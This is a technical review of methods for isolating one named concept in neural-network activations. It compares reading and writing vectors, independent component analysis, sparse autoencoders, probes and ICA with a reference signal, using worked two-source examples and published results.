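# Extracting a named concept from neural network activations with constrained independent component analysis and supervised sparse autoencoders

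## Recovering one named concept from mixed activations

Constrained decomposition is a family of methods that separate one concept from the other signals in a neural network's internal state. The user chooses the concept in advance and supplies labelled examples or a known direction for it. The method then separates the remaining signals without labels, using statistical independence or sparsity. The two main techniques are independent component analysis (ICA), a signal-processing method whose basic theory dates mainly from the 1990s, and the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small auxiliary network that interpretability researchers train on the activations of larger ones. The evidence for constrained ICA comes from brain, heart and audio signals, and no published work seems to have applied it to a language model's activations. Researchers have trained constrained SAEs on such activations directly.

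### Activations as sums of directions

An activation is the vector of numbers that a network produces at one layer for one input or token (a word or piece of a word). In GPT-2 Small, an early language model, this vector has 768 entries. Single entries are hard to interpret. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes neurons that respond strongly to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore now look for concepts along directions that span many neurons. This search is based on the linear representation hypothesis. The strong version of this hypothesis is that an activation is approximately a weighted sum of fixed directions, one per concept, and that adding more of a direction to the activation pushes the network's behaviour towards that concept.

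It is surprising that activations in a highly nonlinear network should add. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) tested this on an image model in *From superposition to sparse codes*. They added the activation for a picture of an elephant to the activation for a picture of a pink ball, and compared the sum with the activation for one picture containing both. Across ten such sets of pictures, the sum matched the combined picture's activation better than a baseline (p < 0.00001), while adding raw pixels showed no such effect (p ≈ 0.88). This is limited evidence because it comes from only ten sets and one model. Barez and colleagues also list nonlinear representations, and they treat linearity as an approximation that holds in some settings.

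Where it does hold, the linear mixing model describes the activation:

x = As = a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + … + aₙsₙ

Here x is the activation after subtraction of its mean, s lists the strengths of the hidden sources for that token, and A is the mixing matrix. Column aᵢ of A is the writing vector of source i, the direction along which that source adds to the activation. One source is the named concept, a property that a person picked beforehand and can label, such as toxicity or birth city. The analyst sees x for many tokens but knows neither A nor s. Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, introduce the same equation with the example of two people talking in a room while two microphones each record a different mixture of their voices. The entries of the activation correspond to the microphones, and tokens correspond to moments in time.

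### Writing vectors and reading vectors

Take an activation with only two entries and two independent sources, each with mean zero and variance one. Source s₁ is the named concept and s₂ is something else. Their writing vectors are a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (0.6, 0.8), both of length one and 53 degrees apart. The activation is then

x = (s₁ + 0.6s₂, 0.8s₂)

The dot product of x with the concept's writing vector, a₁, is s₁ + 0.6s₂, so the unwanted source accounts for about 26% of the variance of the result (0.36 out of 1.36). The second entry of x depends only on the unwanted source, and subtracting 0.75 times that entry from the first leaves exactly s₁. This is the same as taking the dot product of x with w₁ = (1, −0.75), the reading vector of the first source, which is the vector whose dot product with the activation gives the source's strength. It lies about 37 degrees from a₁. For a token with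 s₁ = 2 and s₂ = −1, the activation is (1.4, −0.8). Its dot product with the writing vector is 1.4, and with the reading vector it is 2, the correct strength.

The reading vectors are the rows of the unmixing matrix W = A⁻¹, which in this example are (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25). Because WA = I, each reading vector has a dot product of 1 with its own writing vector and 0 with every other writing vector. So w₁ is perpendicular to every writing vector except a₁, and it points along a₁ only if a₁ is also perpendicular to all the others.

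Confusing the two vectors also causes errors when steering a network. Adding a₁ to an activation raises s₁ by one and leaves s₂ unchanged. Adding the reading vector w₁ instead raises s₁ by 1.56 and lowers s₂ by 0.94, so it also changes a concept that nobody meant to change. Barez and colleagues define a linearly represented concept with one vector for both adding and measuring. They say that the measurement is approximate, and this example shows that the approximation can be rough.

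The standard treatment of this distinction is a brain imaging paper by Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. They constructed a two-channel case in which two experimental conditions differ only in the first channel. The best linear classifier still puts twice as much weight on the second channel, because that channel helps to cancel correlated noise. The classifier's output correlates with the condition at 0.92, against 0.83 for the first channel alone. A surgeon who used large weights to locate a function could therefore cut in the wrong place. Haufe and colleagues use the data's covariance to convert reading vectors into writing vectors. In the two-source example, the covariance matrix of x has rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64), and multiplying it by w₁ returns (1, 0), which is a₁. This step requires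 the source to be uncorrelated with the others.

The same algebra applies to any linear mixture. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) applies ordinary ICA, without a reference, to language-model activations. It uses a "reading map" to score tokens and the pseudoinverse of that map, the "writing map", for interventions.

### What independent component analysis assumes

The discussion so far took A as known, but ICA estimates A from x alone. It can do this because it assumes that the sources are statistically independent, meaning that the value of one carries no information about the value of another. Independence is a stronger condition than zero correlation. In an example from Hyvärinen and Oja, a pair of variables takes the values (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0) with equal probability. Their correlation is zero, but if the first variable is 1, the second must be 0.

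*Independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen, 2013) states the conditions under which the data and assumptions together determine the components, a property called identifiability. The sources must be independent, and at most one may have a Gaussian distribution. The mixing matrix A must be invertible and square, so there must be as many sources as entries in the activation.

Most algorithms begin with whitening, a linear change of coordinates after which all components are uncorrelated and have variance one. In the two-source example the activations vary most along a line at 27 degrees, with variance 1.6, and least at right angles to it, with variance 0.4. Principal component analysis, which ranks directions by variance, would stop at those two. Neither is a writing vector; the 27-degree line merely runs halfway between a₁ and a₂. Whitening rescales both to variance one. In the new coordinates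 the writing vectors are perpendicular, reading and writing vectors coincide, and the only thing left to find is a rotation. (The 37-degree gap comes back on the return to the original coordinates.)

Correlations cannot determine the rotation, because whitened data stay white under any rotation. If the sources are Gaussian, no other statistic of the data can determine it either. As Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Morioka (2023) explain in *Nonlinear independent component analysis for principled disentanglement in unsupervised deep learning*, the density of a white Gaussian depends only on distance from the origin, so rotating the sources does not change the distribution of the data.

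By the central limit theorem, a mixture of independent non-Gaussian sources tends to look more Gaussian than the sources themselves. ICA therefore searches for the directions along which the whitened data look least Gaussian. One measure of non-Gaussianity is kurtosis, which for a variable y with mean zero and variance one equals E[y⁴] − 3 and is zero for a Gaussian. Suppose both sources in the example have kurtosis 3, the value for the sharply peaked Laplace distribution. Projecting the data onto a direction at angle θ from the first source gives cos θ · s₁ + sin θ · s₂, whose kurtosis is 3(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ). The kurtosis is 3 when the direction isolates one source and falls to 1.5 halfway between them. Over a full turn it has four peaks, one each for s₁, −s₁, s₂ and −s₂. With n sources there are 2n peaks.

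All of these peaks are equally good under the objective, so ICA leaves the sign, scale and order of the components undetermined. Reversing the signs of both s₁ and a₁ leaves x unchanged, and so does doubling one and halving the other. The convention of giving each source unit variance settles the scale but not the sign. The order is arbitrary because any permutation matrix P turns x = As into x = (AP⁻¹)(Ps), which is the same model with the sources shuffled. Most algorithms also start from a random point, as Hyvärinen notes, so the order changes from run to run and analysts have to match up the components afterwards. Someone separating two voices can identify each by listening, but someone looking for toxicity among several hundred components has to search for it again after every run, and may find it with its sign reversed.

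### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Basic ICA returns at most as many components as the activation has entries. Many researchers suspect that networks store far more concepts than that, in overlapping directions. This is the superposition hypothesis, which Barez and colleagues say is still unproven for large language models.

If it is true, exact linear reading fails. If the example had a third source, with writing vector a₃ = (0.6, −0.8), a reading vector for s₁ would have to be perpendicular to both a₂ and a₃, and in a plane only the zero vector is. Recovery may still be possible because most concepts are absent from most tokens. An activation of (0.6, −0.8) could be one unit of a₃, or it could be 1.2a₁ − a₂. If sources are rarely active, the explanation with a single source is more likely.

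An SAE turns that bet into a training objective. An encoder maps the activation to a long code z, usually several times longer than the activation itself, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from the code:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training minimises the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² plus a penalty λ‖z‖₁ on the sum of the code's entries. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) also describe a common alternative that drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest entries of the code. Each entry is a latent. Its column in the decoder is a writing vector, and its row in the encoder acts as a reading vector followed by a threshold. SAEs also have a scale problem, because training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the code and lengthening the decoder columns to compensate. Developers usually prevent this by fixing the columns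 at length one.

ICA keeps all the information in the whitened data and optimizes for independence, whereas an SAE allows some reconstruction error in exchange for short descriptions and does not explicitly optimize for independence. In practice the two methods find related structure, because a rare concept is also strongly non-Gaussian. For example, an on/off property that holds for 1% of tokens has a kurtosis of about 95. Liu and Han found that the decoder directions of public SAEs are substantially more non-Gaussian than random directions, although SAE training does not optimize for this.

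In theory, SAEs are less reproducible than ICA, since their training has no general guarantee like the one for linear ICA. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of an SAE's features reappear when the random seed changes. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, point out that if two runs produce different extractors, the "same" edit to a concept changes the activation in two different ways.

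### One concept fixed, the rest discovered

The most direct way to find where a model represents a person's birth city is to train a probe, a simple classifier (often logistic regression) that learns to predict the concept from labelled activations. Peng and colleagues review two large evaluations in which simple classifiers on raw activations matched or beat SAEs at detecting a concept specified beforehand. They suggest this is because an SAE's reconstruction cannot contain more information about a token than the original activation did.

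A linear probe yields only one reading vector, and even a perfect one reveals little about the other sources. In an activation with d entries and d sources, a perfect reading vector w₁ determines the hyperplane that contains the other d − 1 writing vectors, but not how they are arranged within it. If the probe's score rises on unexpected text, the probe provides no list of other signals to check.

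An unsupervised decomposition produces a list of components, but birth city may not be among them. SAEs can fail to isolate a concept in several well-documented ways. A larger dictionary may split one latent into several narrower ones. Barez and colleagues note that this can help, as when an unclear latent for "bank" separates into one for investment banks and one for river banks, but that the new latents may also just detect the word "bank" in any context. Several latents may duplicate each other. In absorption, a general latent does not activate on some inputs where it should, because a more specific latent has taken over part of its direction. For example, the latent for words starting with S fails to activate on "short", and a latent for that word activates instead. ICA has a fixed number of components, and a concept that is not statistically distinctive may be blended with its neighbours.

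Peng and colleagues sort the uses of SAEs by whether concepts are inputs, known before the analysis starts, or outputs to be found by it. In constrained decomposition, the named concept is an input and the remaining components are outputs. The prior information about the concept is called the reference, and it may be a signal built from labels or a direction in activation space. The target component is the one that the constraint assigns to the concept, and the residual is everything else in the activation. In the two-source example, a label signal that correlates positively with s₁ and hardly at all with s₂ is enough to single out one of the four peaks, so the target's order and sign are no longer arbitrary. The data can still correct the exact direction, which matters when the labels are noisy.

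Methods of this kind differ in whether they constrain the target's values across tokens, its writing vector, its reading vector, or its place in an SAE's code, where one latent is reserved for the concept. The choice matters even in two dimensions. Fixing the writing vector at (1, 0) is correct and leaves the reading vector to be worked out from a₂, but fixing the reading vector at (1, 0) makes the 26% contamination permanent.

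Constraints also differ in strictness. A constraint can hold exactly, hold within a tolerance, enter the objective as a weighted penalty, or only set the starting point of the search. A strict constraint carries every error in the reference over to the target, while a loose one may let the optimiser drift to a nearby local maximum unrelated to the concept.

Some methods split the residual into further independent components, some split it into free latents (latents trained without labels), and some leave it mixed. A method may also require that the residual contain no information about the concept. Failures of separation are called leakage, which can leave information about the concept in the residual or mix other information into the target component. For example, using a₁ as the reading vector and subtracting the resulting component from the activation leaves a residual of (0, 0.8s₂). This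 residual contains nothing of the concept, so testing it alone would miss the 0.6s₂ that leaked into the target component, s₁ + 0.6s₂.

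## How labelled examples become a reference direction

Suppose someone has labelled several thousand tokens as toxic or not toxic. There are three common ways to turn those labels into a vector. The first is to subtract the mean activation of the non-toxic tokens from that of the toxic ones. The second is to train a linear classifier on the activations and keep its weights. The third is to multiply those weights by the covariance matrix of the activations; Haufe and colleagues call the result an activation pattern. The classifier's weights estimate the concept's reading vector, while the mean difference and the pattern both estimate its writing vector.

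### Three estimators on the two-source example

Take the two-source example again, with x = (s₁ + 0.6s₂, 0.8s₂), and suppose that s₁ is higher by δ on average in the labelled class, while s₂ has the same average in both. Because the mixing is linear, the class means μ₁ and μ₀ differ by

μ₁ − μ₀ = δa₁ + 0·a₂ = (δ, 0)

The difference of means therefore points along the writing vector a₁. The analyst doesn't need to know anything about s₂, because its contribution is the same in both averages and cancels in the subtraction.

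A classifier instead predicts the label from x. Least-squares regression gives weights proportional to C⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), where C is the covariance matrix of the activations. In the example, the inverse of C has rows (1, −0.75) and (−0.75, 2.125), so the weights are proportional to (1, −0.75), the reading vector w₁. Linear discriminant analysis, a standard classifier, uses the covariance within each class, which changes only the length of the weight vector. Logistic regression without a penalty also gives w₁ here, because any weight on s₂ would add noise to its predictions.

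The pattern estimate converts a reading vector w into a writing vector. It is the multiplication by C that already turned w₁ back into a₁, with a denominator added:

a = Cw / (wᵀCw)

*Learning how to explain neural networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) derives such estimates from the requirement that subtracting the estimated signal leaves a remainder uncorrelated with the classifier's output w·x. The denominator of the estimate is the variance of that output, which scales a so that w·a = 1.

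For a least-squares classifier, the pattern and the difference of means always point in the same direction. The classifier's weights are C⁻¹ times the covariance between activation and label, so multiplying them by C returns that covariance. For a yes/no label, the covariance is the difference of means times a constant. This holds for any sources, so agreement between the two estimates isn't evidence that either is right.

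A penalty on the size of the weights breaks the equality. Ridge regression replaces C⁻¹ with (C + λI)⁻¹, and with λ = 1 the weights in the example become proportional to (1, −0.29). These weights are 16 degrees from a₁, compared with 37 degrees for w₁, and about 12% of the variance of their output comes from s₂. Applying the pattern formula to them gives a vector 13 degrees from a₁, whereas the difference of means points exactly along a₁. As λ grows, the weights turn towards the difference of means. A heavily penalised probe can therefore be a poor estimate of the reading vector because it has moved towards the writing vector.

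Haufe and colleagues compared the estimators on 100 simulated recordings with 64 channels, in which the signal made up 10% of the mixture, an unrelated source 60% and noise the rest. Classifier weights correlated with the true writing vector at 0.44 without a penalty, 0.65 with an L1 penalty and 0.76 with an L2 penalty. All the pattern estimates scored between 0.96 and 0.99, and the covariance of each channel with the label did equally well. Using each channel's correlation with the label instead gave only 0.87, because dividing by a channel's standard deviation shrinks the entries where the unrelated source is strong. A difference of means computed on activations with every entry standardised would be distorted in the same way unless it was converted back to the original units.

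### Distractors

A distractor is a signal that is unrelated to the concept but still changes the classifier's weights. Examples include the correlated noise in the two-channel case from Haufe and colleagues and a heartbeat that leaks into a brain recording.

Kindermans and colleagues show that, with one signal and one distractor in two dimensions, rotating the distractor rotates the weight vector, whereas rotating the signal changes only the weight vector's length and possibly its sign. In the running example, moving a₂ from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.8, 0.6) moves the reading vector from (1, −0.75) to (1, −1.33), which increases its angle from a₁ from 37 to 53 degrees. The concept has not changed, and the difference of means still points along (1, 0).

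The classifier's weight vector also depends on the units of each axis. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) multiplied the axis carrying the concept by 1,000 in a two-dimensional test. The classifier's weight on that axis shrank as the scale grew, so its weight vector turned away from the concept. In the running example, scaling the concept axis by only 10 changes the writing vector to (10, 0) and the reading vector to (0.1, −0.75). They are then 82 degrees apart, though each is still correct for its own purpose.

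Distractors also make classifier weights harder to estimate. Multiplying by C⁻¹ divides the mean difference by the variance along each principal direction, which magnifies small sampling errors in directions where the activations vary little. In the two-source example the variances, 1.6 and 0.4, differ only by a factor of four, but they can differ much more in an activation with thousands of entries.

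### How far the directions diverge in trained networks

Pahde and colleagues tested the distinction on image classifiers. They studied concept activation vectors, which are directions meant to point from activations without a concept to activations with it. Researchers usually take these vectors from the weights of a classifier trained to separate the two groups of activations. Pahde and colleagues instead computed the pattern estimate from the labels, which for a yes/no concept is the difference between the two groups' means.

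The researchers planted concepts in the images so that they would know the correct direction for each one. They printed a timestamp on 1% of the melanoma images in a collection of skin photographs, and brightened 20% of the hand X-rays in one age group of a bone-age dataset. They also generated ten classes of artificial birds, each defined by a single body part. They then compared each image's activation with and without the concept, and took the change as the true direction.

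The pattern was closer to the true direction than the weights of a support vector machine were, across all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, an older image network, and on all three datasets. The support vector machine was better at separating pictures with the concept from pictures without it. The algebra predicts both results, because the pattern is designed to estimate the concept's direction, while the support vector machine is designed to separate the two groups of pictures.

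These vectors can be used to test whether a network's output depends on a concept, by checking whether a small step along the vector raises the output. Suppose a later layer of the two-source network reads only s₂, with weights (0, 1.25). A step along the writing vector a₁ correctly leaves its output unchanged. A step along w₁ also lowers s₂, so the test would wrongly show that the concept suppresses an unrelated output. Pahde and colleagues found this error in a two-dimensional simulation, where the measured sensitivity varied with the angle of the distractor. On the artificial birds, where the class depends on the body part by design, the pattern gave a perfect score on all three networks tested. Classifier weights scored lower on VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0 but matched that score on ResNet18.

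Pahde and colleagues also trained networks to stop relying on the planted concepts, by penalising dependence along each estimated direction. On VGG16, the share of the network's decision attributed to the timestamp fell from 0.62 to 0.26 with the pattern, but only to 0.54 with the best classifier-based direction. On ResNet18 it barely changed, from 0.30 to 0.28 with the pattern and 0.29 with the best classifier-based direction. The pattern raised ResNet18's accuracy from 0.54 to 0.73 on images that all carried a timestamp, but lowered it from 0.84 to 0.76 on clean images. The pattern's advantage is thus much more consistent in estimating a concept's direction than in correcting a network's reliance on it. In the version published in 2025, Pahde and colleagues extended the tests to ReXNet and a Vision Transformer. They recommend classifier weights for detecting whether a concept is present.

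In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) directly compared the weight and pattern vectors of probes trained on language model activations. They took activations from the written reasoning of LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, copied each one into a run where the model had to answer immediately, and labelled it by whether it led to the right answer. They trained 150 probes, one for each combination of 25 tasks, three layers and two models. The median cosine between a probe's weights and its pattern was 0.30 for LLaMA and 0.23 for Qwen, or angles of about 73 and 77 degrees.

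The weights were also less stable. Each probe had five versions, trained on overlapping sets of questions, and Mehrafarin and Konstas compared the two least similar. The median cosine between those two was 0.82 in LLaMA and 0.84 in Qwen for the weights, compared with 0.99 for both the pattern and the difference of means. The pattern and the difference of means also had a median cosine of 0.99 with each other, but the algebra nearly guarantees this. The labels here describe how an activation works in a patching experiment, which is rather different from toxicity or birth city, so the exact angles may not hold for concepts like those.

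### When the label carries a second concept

All of this assumed that s₂ has the same average in both classes. Labelled collections often violate that assumption. Toxic comments may also be shorter, angrier or more often about politics than the comments used for comparison. Suppose s₂ rises with the label by half as much as s₁. Then

μ₁ − μ₀ = δ(a₁ + 0.5a₂) = δ(1.3, 0.4)

which is 17 degrees away from a₁. The classifier goes wrong too. If the sources are uncorrelated and have variance one within each class, its weights are proportional to C⁻¹(1.3, 0.4) = (1, −0.125), where C is now the covariance within classes. Those weights read s₁ + 0.5s₂, so a fifth of the variance within each class comes from the unwanted source. Applying the pattern formula to them leads straight back to the direction of (1.3, 0.4).

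| Estimator | Vector it estimates | Clean labels | Confounded labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | writing | (1, 0) | (1.3, 0.4) |
| Classifier weights | reading | (1, −0.75) | (1, −0.125) |
| Pattern from those weights | writing | (1, 0) | (1.3, 0.4) |

(The table gives directions only; the lengths are arbitrary.)

More data of the same kind makes the estimated direction more precise but does not correct its bias. If δ is two standard deviations, random sampling moves the estimate by about 2 degrees with 100 examples per class and by about 0.2 degrees with 10,000, but in both cases the estimate is centred on a direction that is 17 degrees off.

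Held-out accuracy does not reveal the problem either if the held-out examples come from the same collection. If δ is two standard deviations, the classes are equally common and the sources are Gaussian within each class, the contaminated classifier labels 86.8% of such examples correctly, compared with 84.1% for the true reading vector, because s₂ helps predict the label in this collection. On new text where s₂ is no longer associated with the label, the contaminated classifier's accuracy falls to 81.4%, while the true reading vector's stays at 84.1%.

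Changing how the examples are collected does help. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, point out that other factors must be controlled for the difference of means to give the direction along which activations change with the concept. They studied a set of bird pictures in which every waterbird appears over water and every landbird over land, so bird and background are perfectly confounded. To find the background direction, they pasted each of 64 other birds onto both backgrounds and averaged the change in activation, which cancels the bird because it appears on both sides of the subtraction. When they trained an image model to ignore the background, this direction worked better than the directions from the classifiers they tried.

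Matched pairs are harder to make for text, since rewriting a toxic comment politely usually changes its length and vocabulary. If the data also has labels for a confounding concept, one can instead compare toxic and non-toxic tokens within groups that share the same label for that concept, then average the results. This removes only the labelled confounder.

*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) corrects directions after they have been found. Concepts such as "beard" and "necktie" often occur together in photographs of men, so their directions are similar. The method adds a loss designed to make the directions closer to perpendicular while keeping each one correct for its own concept. Edits along the new directions affected correlated concepts less than edits along the original directions did.

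In the two-source example, though, making the estimates perpendicular moves them too far apart. Suppose the labels for s₂ are confounded in the same way, so that its difference of means points along a₂ + 0.5a₁ = (1.1, 0.8). The two estimates are then 19 degrees apart, while the true writing vectors are 53 degrees apart. Moving the estimates apart somewhat improves them, but spreading them symmetrically until they are perpendicular would put the first one 18 degrees from a₁ on the other side, no better than its original 17 degrees. The labels alone are not enough to determine how far to move them. The damage such an error does to the later separation depends on how strictly a method holds to its reference.

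### Learning both vectors together

Each reading vector must be perpendicular to every other source's writing vector. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, use this constraint to learn pairs of reading and writing vectors for many concepts at once in image networks. Their method needs no labels, and they name the concepts afterwards by comparing them with an annotated set of images, so the method does not search for a concept chosen beforehand.

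The method learns a set of detectors, each with a reading vector and a threshold, so that every image patch activates only a few of them. It then estimates each writing vector with the covariance formula, and a loss term penalises any overlap between one concept's reading vector and another's writing vector. Another loss term uses the network's prediction, which should be uncertain when an edited activation lies exactly on every detector's threshold.

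Doumanoglou and colleagues changed the covariance formula to use only the patches where the detector finds the concept, because many concepts exclude each other. A patch that shows a car does not show a tree, so over all patches the strengths of "car" and "tree" are negatively correlated, and the estimated writing vector for "car" includes some of the "tree" vector with its sign reversed. Among car patches alone, the two strengths may be close to independent.

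Using covariance within the labelled class can also correct for confounded labels, but only with a correct measure of the concept's strength. Within the labelled class of the confounded example, s₁ and s₂ are uncorrelated, so the covariance of the activation with s₁ gives a₁ exactly. But the contaminated classifier measures s₁ + 0.5s₂, and the covariance of the activation with that is again (1.3, 0.4). Graded labels, such as ratings of how toxic each toxic comment is, could avoid this error, provided that s₂ does not rise with the ratings.

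Doumanoglou and colleagues first tested the method on eight-dimensional synthetic activations containing three concepts and two distractors. The detectors matched the three concepts perfectly, and the learned writing vectors aligned with the true ones. The root-mean-square error of the estimated concept strengths was 0.06, but it rose to 0.31 without the loss on overlap. The detectors still found the right concepts without that loss, so a detector can be perfect at deciding whether a concept is present and still measure its strength badly. In the version published in 2026, they call this a toy setting, and the activations of a real network are far more crowded with concepts.

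Real networks have no true vectors to compare with, so the team built a substitute. They altered an image step by step to increase a detector's reading, recorded how the activations moved, and fitted a line through the movement. In ResNet18 and EfficientNet, about 90% of the learned writing vectors had a cosine above 0.7 with this line. The agreement was visibly worse when the covariance formula used all patches instead of only those with the concept. A cosine of 0.7 is far above chance in a space with hundreds of dimensions, but it still allows an angle of about 45 degrees. The line itself also depends on which image changes the optimisation happens to make. The loss on overlap was important in the synthetic test but made little difference here. Its value was already low without training on it, possibly because vectors in high-dimensional spaces tend to be nearly perpendicular.

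### Reference signals and reference directions

A reference signal has one value per example, such as a label or a toxicity rating for each token. A reference direction is one vector with as many entries as the activation. The methods in the following sections differ in which they accept, so converting between signals and directions is useful.

The writing vector for a signal r is its covariance with the activation x divided by its variance, a = cov(x, r) / var(r). For labels of 0 and 1, this equals the mean activation of the examples labelled 1 minus the mean activation of those labelled 0. The reading vector for r is the vector of least-squares weights C⁻¹cov(x, r), where C is the covariance matrix of the activations. The dot product of a reading vector with each activation gives a signal again.

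A writing vector needs an extra step, because its dot product with the activation would include other sources, as a₁ does with 0.6s₂. The step is to solve the pattern formula for w:

w = C⁻¹a / (aᵀC⁻¹a)

For a₁ this gives (1, −0.75). Of all the vectors whose dot product with a is 1, this one's output has the smallest variance, so it passes the concept at full strength and suppresses everything else as far as a linear reading can. Haufe and colleagues recommend the conversion when the writing vector comes from one dataset and will be applied to another with different distractors. The covariance is then computed from the new data, which need no labels. This suits language models, where labelled tokens are scarce and unlabelled ones are easy to collect. The labels supply a, which is comparatively stable, and a much larger set of activations supplies C. The conversion still requires that a be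 correct and that the concept be uncorrelated with the other sources in the new data. Starting from (1.3, 0.4) instead of a₁, the formula gives (0.8, −0.1), whose output is 0.8s₁ + 0.4s₂.

Converting a signal to a direction and back produces a different signal. Suppose half the tokens carry the label and s₁ is one standard deviation higher on average among them. The label then has a correlation of only 0.5 with s₁. But with clean labels the least-squares weights w are proportional to w₁, so the new signal w·x equals s₁ up to scale. Unlike the yes/no label, this signal is graded, and it can be computed for tokens that nobody labelled.

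Converting labels to a direction can also discard information, because both formulas use only covariances. If toxic tokens had strongly positive values of s₁ in some contexts and equally strong negative values in others, the class means could coincide, in which case both formulas would return the zero vector. The labels would still be informative, and a method that compared them with the square of each component could pick out s₁.

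## Independent component analysis with a reference signal

ICA with reference (ICA-R) is ordinary ICA with the added requirement that one component stay close to a reference signal, such as a toxicity label for each token. It extracts only that component and leaves the rest of the activation mixed. Published tests of ICA-R use recordings, images or synthetic data.

### From ordering components to following a reference

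*Constrained Independent Component Analysis* (Lu and Rajapakse, 2000) uses constrained optimisation to fix the order and scale of ICA's components, which are otherwise arbitrary. It fixes the scale by holding each row of the unmixing matrix at length one, and the order by requiring each component to have at least as much kurtosis (or variance) as the next. In one test, Lu and Rajapakse mixed a sharply peaked signal, a Gaussian one and a flat one, and the algorithm returned them in that order, with kurtosis of 32.82, about 0 and −1.27. This makes the order reproducible, but the component with the highest kurtosis could represent toxicity or a punctuation mark, so the order alone doesn't show which component matches a named concept.

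*Approach and applications of constrained ICA* (Lu and Rajapakse, 2005) later extended the idea to a general framework for adding prior information to ICA. One of its two applications was ICA-R, which Lu and Rajapakse covered in a separate paper in 2006. In ICA-R, the constraint compares a component with an outside signal instead of with the other components.

### The problem for one component

Let r be the reference signal, rescaled to mean zero and variance one, and let y = w·x be the target component, so that w is the reading vector to be found. ICA-R solves this problem:

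maximise J(y) = ρ[E{G(y)} − E{G(v)}]²

subject to E{y²} = 1 and ε(y, r) ≤ ξ

J approximates negentropy, which is the entropy of a Gaussian variable minus the entropy of y when both have the same variance. Negentropy is zero if y is Gaussian and positive otherwise. Calculating it exactly would require the full distribution of y, so the approximation instead compares the average of a non-quadratic function G over the tokens with the average of G for a standard Gaussian variable v. The constant ρ is positive. With G(y) = y⁴, the difference in the brackets is the kurtosis of y. A common choice for peaked distributions is G(y) = log cosh(ay)/a, which depends less on a few extreme values than y⁴ does.

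The condition E{y²} = 1 prevents the search from raising J just by making w longer. The other condition keeps y close to the reference r, as measured by a distance ε, usually −E{yr} or the mean squared difference E{(y − r)²}. Because y and r both have variance one, the mean squared difference equals 2 − 2E{yr}, so the two measures impose the same requirement. With the first measure, a threshold of ξ = −0.6 requires y to have a correlation of at least 0.6 with r, which also determines the sign of the component.

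The reference can also be a direction. *Remote photoplethysmography with constrained ICA using periodicity and chrominance constraints* (Macwan, Benezeth and Mansouri, 2018) estimates heart rates from videos of faces, using the slight changes in skin colour caused by the pulse. The method requires y to be periodic and w, the weights on the red, green and blue channels, to stay within a set distance of the weights given by an existing skin-colour formula. On 46 videos of people playing a computer game, its average error was 3.1 beats per minute, compared with 3.8 for the formula alone and 6.0 for ordinary ICA. So ICA can improve on an approximate reading vector, although here the periodicity requirement also helped and there were only three channels.

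To solve the problem, Lu and Rajapakse combine the objective and both conditions in one function, the augmented Lagrangian. Writing g(w) = ε(y, r) − ξ and h(w) = E{y²} − 1, it is

L = J(y) − (1/2γ)[max{0, μ + γg(w)}² − μ²] − λh(w) − (γ/2)h(w)²

The multipliers μ and λ set how strongly each condition counts, and γ is a fixed positive penalty. The algorithm repeats three updates:

w ← w + (η/d) C⁻¹∇L

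μ ← max{0, μ + γg(w)}

λ ← λ + γh(w)

The first is a Newton-like step, where η is the step size, C is the covariance matrix of the activations, ∇L is the gradient of L with respect to w, and d is a single number that approximates the curvature of L. If ε is −E{yr}, the closeness condition adds to each step a multiple of C⁻¹E{xr}, the least-squares reading vector that a linear probe would learn from the same labels. While y is too far from the reference, μ grows and the steps turn w towards the probe's weights. Once y is close enough, μ shrinks, and when it reaches zero the search depends only on non-Gaussianity.

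Later versions changed the optimiser. *A Novel Algorithm for Independent Component Analysis with Reference* (Mi, 2014) reports that Lin and colleagues whitened the data first and rescaled w to length one after every step, which replaced the λ update and roughly halved the running time. *A constrained ICA-EMD Model for Group Level fMRI Analysis* (2019) describes a version that replaces the Newton-like step with a fixed-point iteration.

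### Choosing the threshold

Suppose that in the two-source example the reference has a correlation of 0.5 with s₁, the named concept, and 0.25 with s₂. Toxicity labels might have these correlations if the annotators also reacted to an angry tone. The sources are independent, and both have kurtosis 3. Every output with variance one has the form cos θ · s₁ + sin θ · s₂, and its correlation with the reference is 0.5 cos θ + 0.25 sin θ. This correlation reaches its maximum of 0.56 at θ = 27°, so the output closest to the reference is a mixture of the two sources.

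| Minimum correlation | Range of θ allowed | Sources in the range | Share of the range that slopes towards s₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | −42° to 96° | s₁ and s₂ | 37% |
| 0.40 | −18° to 71° | s₁ | 29% |
| 0.50 | 0° to 53° | s₁ | 15% |
| 0.55 | 16° to 37° | none | 0% |

A threshold of 0.20 is too loose because it also admits s₂, so the search can return s₂ instead of the target. A threshold of 0.55 is too tight because only mixtures of the sources satisfy it, so any output that does is wrong. A valid threshold must be higher than the reference's correlation with every unwanted source, but no higher than its correlation with the target. In this example that means above 0.25 and at most 0.5, but an analyst with real data doesn't know these limits in advance.

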